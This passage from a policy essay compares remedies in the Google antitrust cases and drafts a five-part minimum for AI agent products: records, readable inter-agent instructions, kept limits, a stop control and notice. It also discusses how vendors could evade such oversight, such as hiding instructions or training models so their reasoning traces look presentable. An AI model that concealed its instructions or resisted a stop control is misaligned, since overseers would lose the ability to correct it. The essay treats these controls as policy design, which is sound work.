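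Some of this is the normal work of setting up a new body, and the court had allowed a year for it. But the judgment lasts only six years, so a slow start takes away a good part of the time in which advertisers can benefit. Both sides have appealed. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), dated 21 October, notes that the appeal court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

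### How publishers got their price floors back

Website publishers did better in the Virginia case over Google's advertising technology. On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell its ad exchange, but ordered it to change how it treats publishers and rivals. Her remedies included the separate price floors that Google had offered to restore, according to PPC Land, which reported on them before the court unsealed her opinion. Google had said it could implement its whole package of proposed remedies within a year.

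The setting may have returned before the ruling. Relevant Audience, a marketing agency, says Google dropped its uniform price rules in December 2025. If so, the order matters mainly because it would stop Google from bringing the rules back.

Publishers had lacked separate price floors for seven years and advertisers had lacked their opt-out for eleven, so the time since each change probably doesn't explain the different results on its own. The Virginia court had treated the uniform price rules as part of how Google broke the law. In the search case, the illegal acts were Google's contracts with phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers, and the cuts to reports and settings were among the effects of those contracts. Google's offer also made the Virginia court's decision easier, because neither side was defending the old rules.

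Even so, the two sides could not agree on how to word the order. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 41-page draft they filed on 2 October, with their rival wordings side by side in brackets. They disagreed about deadlines, access to data and the powers of the court's monitor. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States might have to wait up to 24 months. Brinkema had not signed a final version when Rijo wrote on 6 October.

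The draft also excludes mobile apps, so a newspaper could not rely on it to set separate minimum prices for ads in its own app. Montoya notes that the court rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation and cut the plaintiffs' proposed term from 15 years to six. But the Department of Justice (2026) reports that Google agreed during the case to disclose how its advertising auctions work. It was therefore possible to get auction rules disclosed in both cases, though only publishers regained a setting.

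### A draft in five parts

The table gives one possible minimum, which could go into a law, a technical standard or a contract. It uses a short list instead of a phrase like "any other metric", and it applies as soon as a vendor changes its product.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Record | The customer can read and export an entry for every action that it paid for or that the product carried out, with enough detail to prevent the same action in future. |
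| Instructions | When one agent gives a task to another, the customer can read everything the second agent received as its task. |
| Limits | If the vendor widens what the product may do with the customer's money, data or authority, or removes a limit the customer could set on these, the customer can keep the old limit with one setting. |
| Stop | The customer can halt the automatic function without that function's cooperation, and the manual controls still work afterwards. |
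| Notice | The vendor gives 90 days' notice before it removes or weakens any of these, and states what customers will no longer be able to do. |

The draft leaves out reasoning traces, because vendors required to show them might be tempted to train models to make them look presentable. Vendors can do less to improve the appearance of instructions to a subagent, because the subagent has to be able to follow them.

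### Records and instructions

Under the first part, Google would have had to account for all 200 of the flower shop's clicks after it raised its reporting threshold in 2020. It could have withheld the wording of the rare searches behind 40 of those clicks, as long as it gave the shop another way to find and block bad matches, such as the total cost of each common word. Google already bills for each click, so it has the data. Its main costs would have been building a report that protects privacy and any income it lost when advertisers blocked more searches.

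A minimum requirement would change coding agents less than personal agents, since Codex and Claude Code already record the commands they run. It would still have allowed Anthropic to replace file names with "Read 3 files", because users could bring the names back with a keypress. Someone who asks a personal agent to book a hotel would be able to see which sites the agent visited and what personal details it typed into them.

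A vendor could technically comply by keeping records too vague to use. An entry such as "Edited files" doesn't give the payroll company enough detail to write a rule that would prevent the next mistake. A regulator could test the wording by giving an experienced customer a sample of entries and asking them to block the recorded actions.

The second part would have stopped OpenAI from encrypting Codex's instructions to subagents without also giving developers a readable version. When 40 tests went missing, the payroll company could have found out whether the main agent or the subagent made the mistake. Storage would cost very little. The proposal that developers made to OpenAI limits each message to 8 KiB, so 10,000 messages a day would take up at most 82 megabytes.

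The easiest way around this part would be to put the real instruction somewhere the customer can't read it. For example, the main agent's message could say "Do task 14", with the details in a shared memory hidden from the customer. The draft therefore covers everything the second agent received as its task. It also rules out a summary that a model writes afterwards, because the summary might omit the phrase that caused the error.

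This wording would fail if agents stopped exchanging text and began exchanging numbers that people can't read. A regulator would then have to ban that design for some uses or accept that nobody can read the instructions.

### Limits, stops and notice

Google's advertisers would have gained most from the third part. They could have kept their opt-out in 2014 and used the same setting to decline the later changes. Google would have lost revenue from matches that advertisers didn't want, and some shops would have missed good customers by keeping a strict match out of habit. Google could have limited the testing burden by using a single switch for all four expansions between 2012 and 2019, which would have produced two combinations to test instead of the 16 produced by separate switches.

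The draft also covers limits that the customer could set, because of what happened to publishers. When Google ended separate price floors, it took away publishers' means of restraining its ad server, though it did not widen what the ad server could do. Under the same wording, Anthropic would have needed to offer some other firm cap on the cost of thinking when it withdrew thinking budgets. A limit in dollars would do, so Anthropic could still have let the model decide how to use its tokens.

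A vendor might keep the strict setting but penalize people who use it, for example by charging them more, resetting their choice after each update or withholding unrelated features. A general ban on retaliation may not prevent this. The search court rejected such a ban because it did not specify which acts counted, and retaliation can be hard to tell apart from tough business conduct. The rule would therefore have to name the penalties it forbids.

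The fourth part would have required Boeing to let pilots turn off MCAS without losing their electric thumb switches, as the older 737's wiring allowed. The wiring would probably have added little cost. But Boeing would have had to acknowledge MCAS as a separate function that pilots might need to stop, which could have led to the simulator training it wanted to avoid.

For the payroll company, this part of the requirement means a single control that halts all its own agents while staff can still log in and pay people by hand. Fifty agents that each issue a command every two seconds issue 1,500 a minute, so walking from desk to desk to stop them would be much too slow. The words "without that function's cooperation" rule out a control that only sends the model a request to stop, which a vendor could otherwise claim was enough. A control that lets every running command finish would be harder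 to detect from documents alone, but a timed drill would reveal it.

The notice requirement is the part of the draft that is easiest for vendors to meet, but it also protects customers the least. With 90 days' warning, the accountant who relied on o3 could have compared it with GPT-5 before losing access, and Codex users could have objected before the encryption shipped. Google's advertisers would have had more time to complain, but no other company could have replaced Google. Notice would have helped them later, though, by prompting them to record how they used the opt-out before they lost it.

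A vendor could easily weaken this duty by burying the notice among hundreds of other changes in a release, so it should have to send the notice directly to customers who used the control in the past year. In an emergency, such as a log that exposes passwords, the vendor could withdraw the feature immediately, explain why the same day and provide a replacement within 90 days.

### Objections

OpenAI could fairly object that readable instructions would show competitors how its agents divide up work. The search judgment protects trade secrets by letting the committee see more than the public does. That works for auction rules, but the payroll company can't ask a committee to debug its software. The company needs to read its own messages, and its contract could forbid it to publish them or train models on them. A competitor might break such a contract, so the rule would carry a real risk for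 OpenAI. But the customer has a strong claim to see these instructions because they direct an agent to change the customer's files.

Privacy is a stronger objection to open-ended duties than to a fixed list. The search court worried about advertisers asking for ages and locations because of the phrase "any other metric", which the draft does not contain. Longer records can still create new risks. The payroll company's logs may contain employees' wages and bank details, so the company should decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

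Critics may also say that a minimum would freeze the design of products. The search court called the case law "unwavering" that judges should not redesign products, and gave this as one reason for refusing to make Google show users a choice of search engines. Legislators and safety regulators have more freedom than antitrust judges, but a minimum they set could still freeze designs. A vendor can also show a required screen for years without much effect on what people use. Google has had to offer a choice of search engines on Android phones in Europe since 2020, and a study the court cited found that its market share fell by only 0.5% to 1.5%.

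The draft describes what a customer must be able to do, rather than what the screen should look like, so that it won't become outdated as quickly. Even so, the part on instructions may look dated in a few years because it assumes that agents hand tasks to one another in text. A fixed date for reviewing the rules would help, though vendors would also use each review to ask for weaker ones.

Overload is a better argument against notices than against records, because people can leave records until they need them but have to read notices on the day they arrive. The search court had good reason to want a threshold for notices, since an advertiser who received several a day would soon stop reading them. The draft limits notices to changes in its other four parts for the same reason.

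The burden on small vendors is a stronger objection. Suppose the records and controls take half of one engineer's time, which costs $90,000 a year. That is 18% of revenue for a company that earns $500,000, and 0.018% for one that earns $500 million. Exempting small companies would remove that burden but leave their customers at risk, since a payroll agent from a three-person firm can send as many wages to the wrong bank as one from a large firm. It would make more sense to vary the duties by what the product can do. An agent that only drafts emails might need just a record and notice, while one that sends payments would need all five parts.

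Some agents act too quickly for any person to supervise them in real time. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a second and the overseer needs 20 seconds to notice a fault and press stop, 20,000 payments will already have gone out. A stop button alone gives little protection, so the customer should also be able to set a limit in advance, such as a pause after every 500 payments until a person or a separate program has checked a sample. These pauses would delay the agent's work, which is reasonable for payments but might be unacceptable in a system that blocks cyberattacks. For that system, the customer could instead limit which machines the agent may disconnect.

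### Which kind of rule

The five parts don't all need the same kind of rule. A fixed list of required features works for records, readable instructions and notices, because a regulator can easily check whether they exist. A court can also supervise such a list. In explaining its final judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited the principle that judges should not impose a duty they can't explain or adequately supervise.

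A stop control needs to be tested in use, because a button can exist and still fail. The regulator could plant a fault, ask trained customers to halt the product, and pass it if at least 75% succeed in time. The number of testers matters. If 80% of all customers could halt a good product in time and only 60% could halt a poor one, a test with few people could fail the good product or pass the poor one by chance.

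| Testers | Chance that the good product fails | Chance that the poor product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 13% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.1% |

A test with 100 people is much fairer to vendors and safer for customers, but it is too expensive to repeat after every weekly update. It would be more practical to run it before a launch and after any change to the control.

Limits vary too much between products to list completely, so it would be better to ban vendors from removing a limit without providing an equivalent. Such a ban could also cover useful features beyond the minimum. But "equivalent" is hard to define. The search court rejected a ban on conduct "substantially similar" to what it had prohibited, partly because the plaintiffs gave no examples of what would count. A ban on removal would need examples of what is and isn't equivalent. For instance, a negative keyword that misses plurals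 and synonyms would not replace a strict match, while a cap in dollars could replace one in tokens.

Such a ban could also make vendors reluctant to offer new controls, since they might never be able to withdraw them. An exemption for features clearly labelled as experimental would reduce that fear. The exemption should expire after a year or so, or vendors would have a reason to call everything experimental.

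Some material will have to stay hidden from customers, but auditors could check whether Google's threshold removes only searches that threaten privacy, or whether the readable copy of an instruction matches the original. Customers who complain to an auditor need protection from the vendor. In the search case, Google wanted its lawyers to see every outside document that the technical committee had considered. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) generally limited the lawyers to material the committee had relied on, because companies might otherwise hesitate to come forward. A similar rule would let the payroll company show an auditor its wage records without automatically handing them to OpenAI.

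An audit often comes too late, however. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted this problem when it considered how to supervise the competitors that will receive Google's data: by the time anyone has a reason to start an audit, the damage has probably happened. It required those companies to requalify every year. AI vendors could face the same requirement for their logs and stop controls, with an extra check whenever they change either, since a coding agent can go through dozens of versions between annual reviews.
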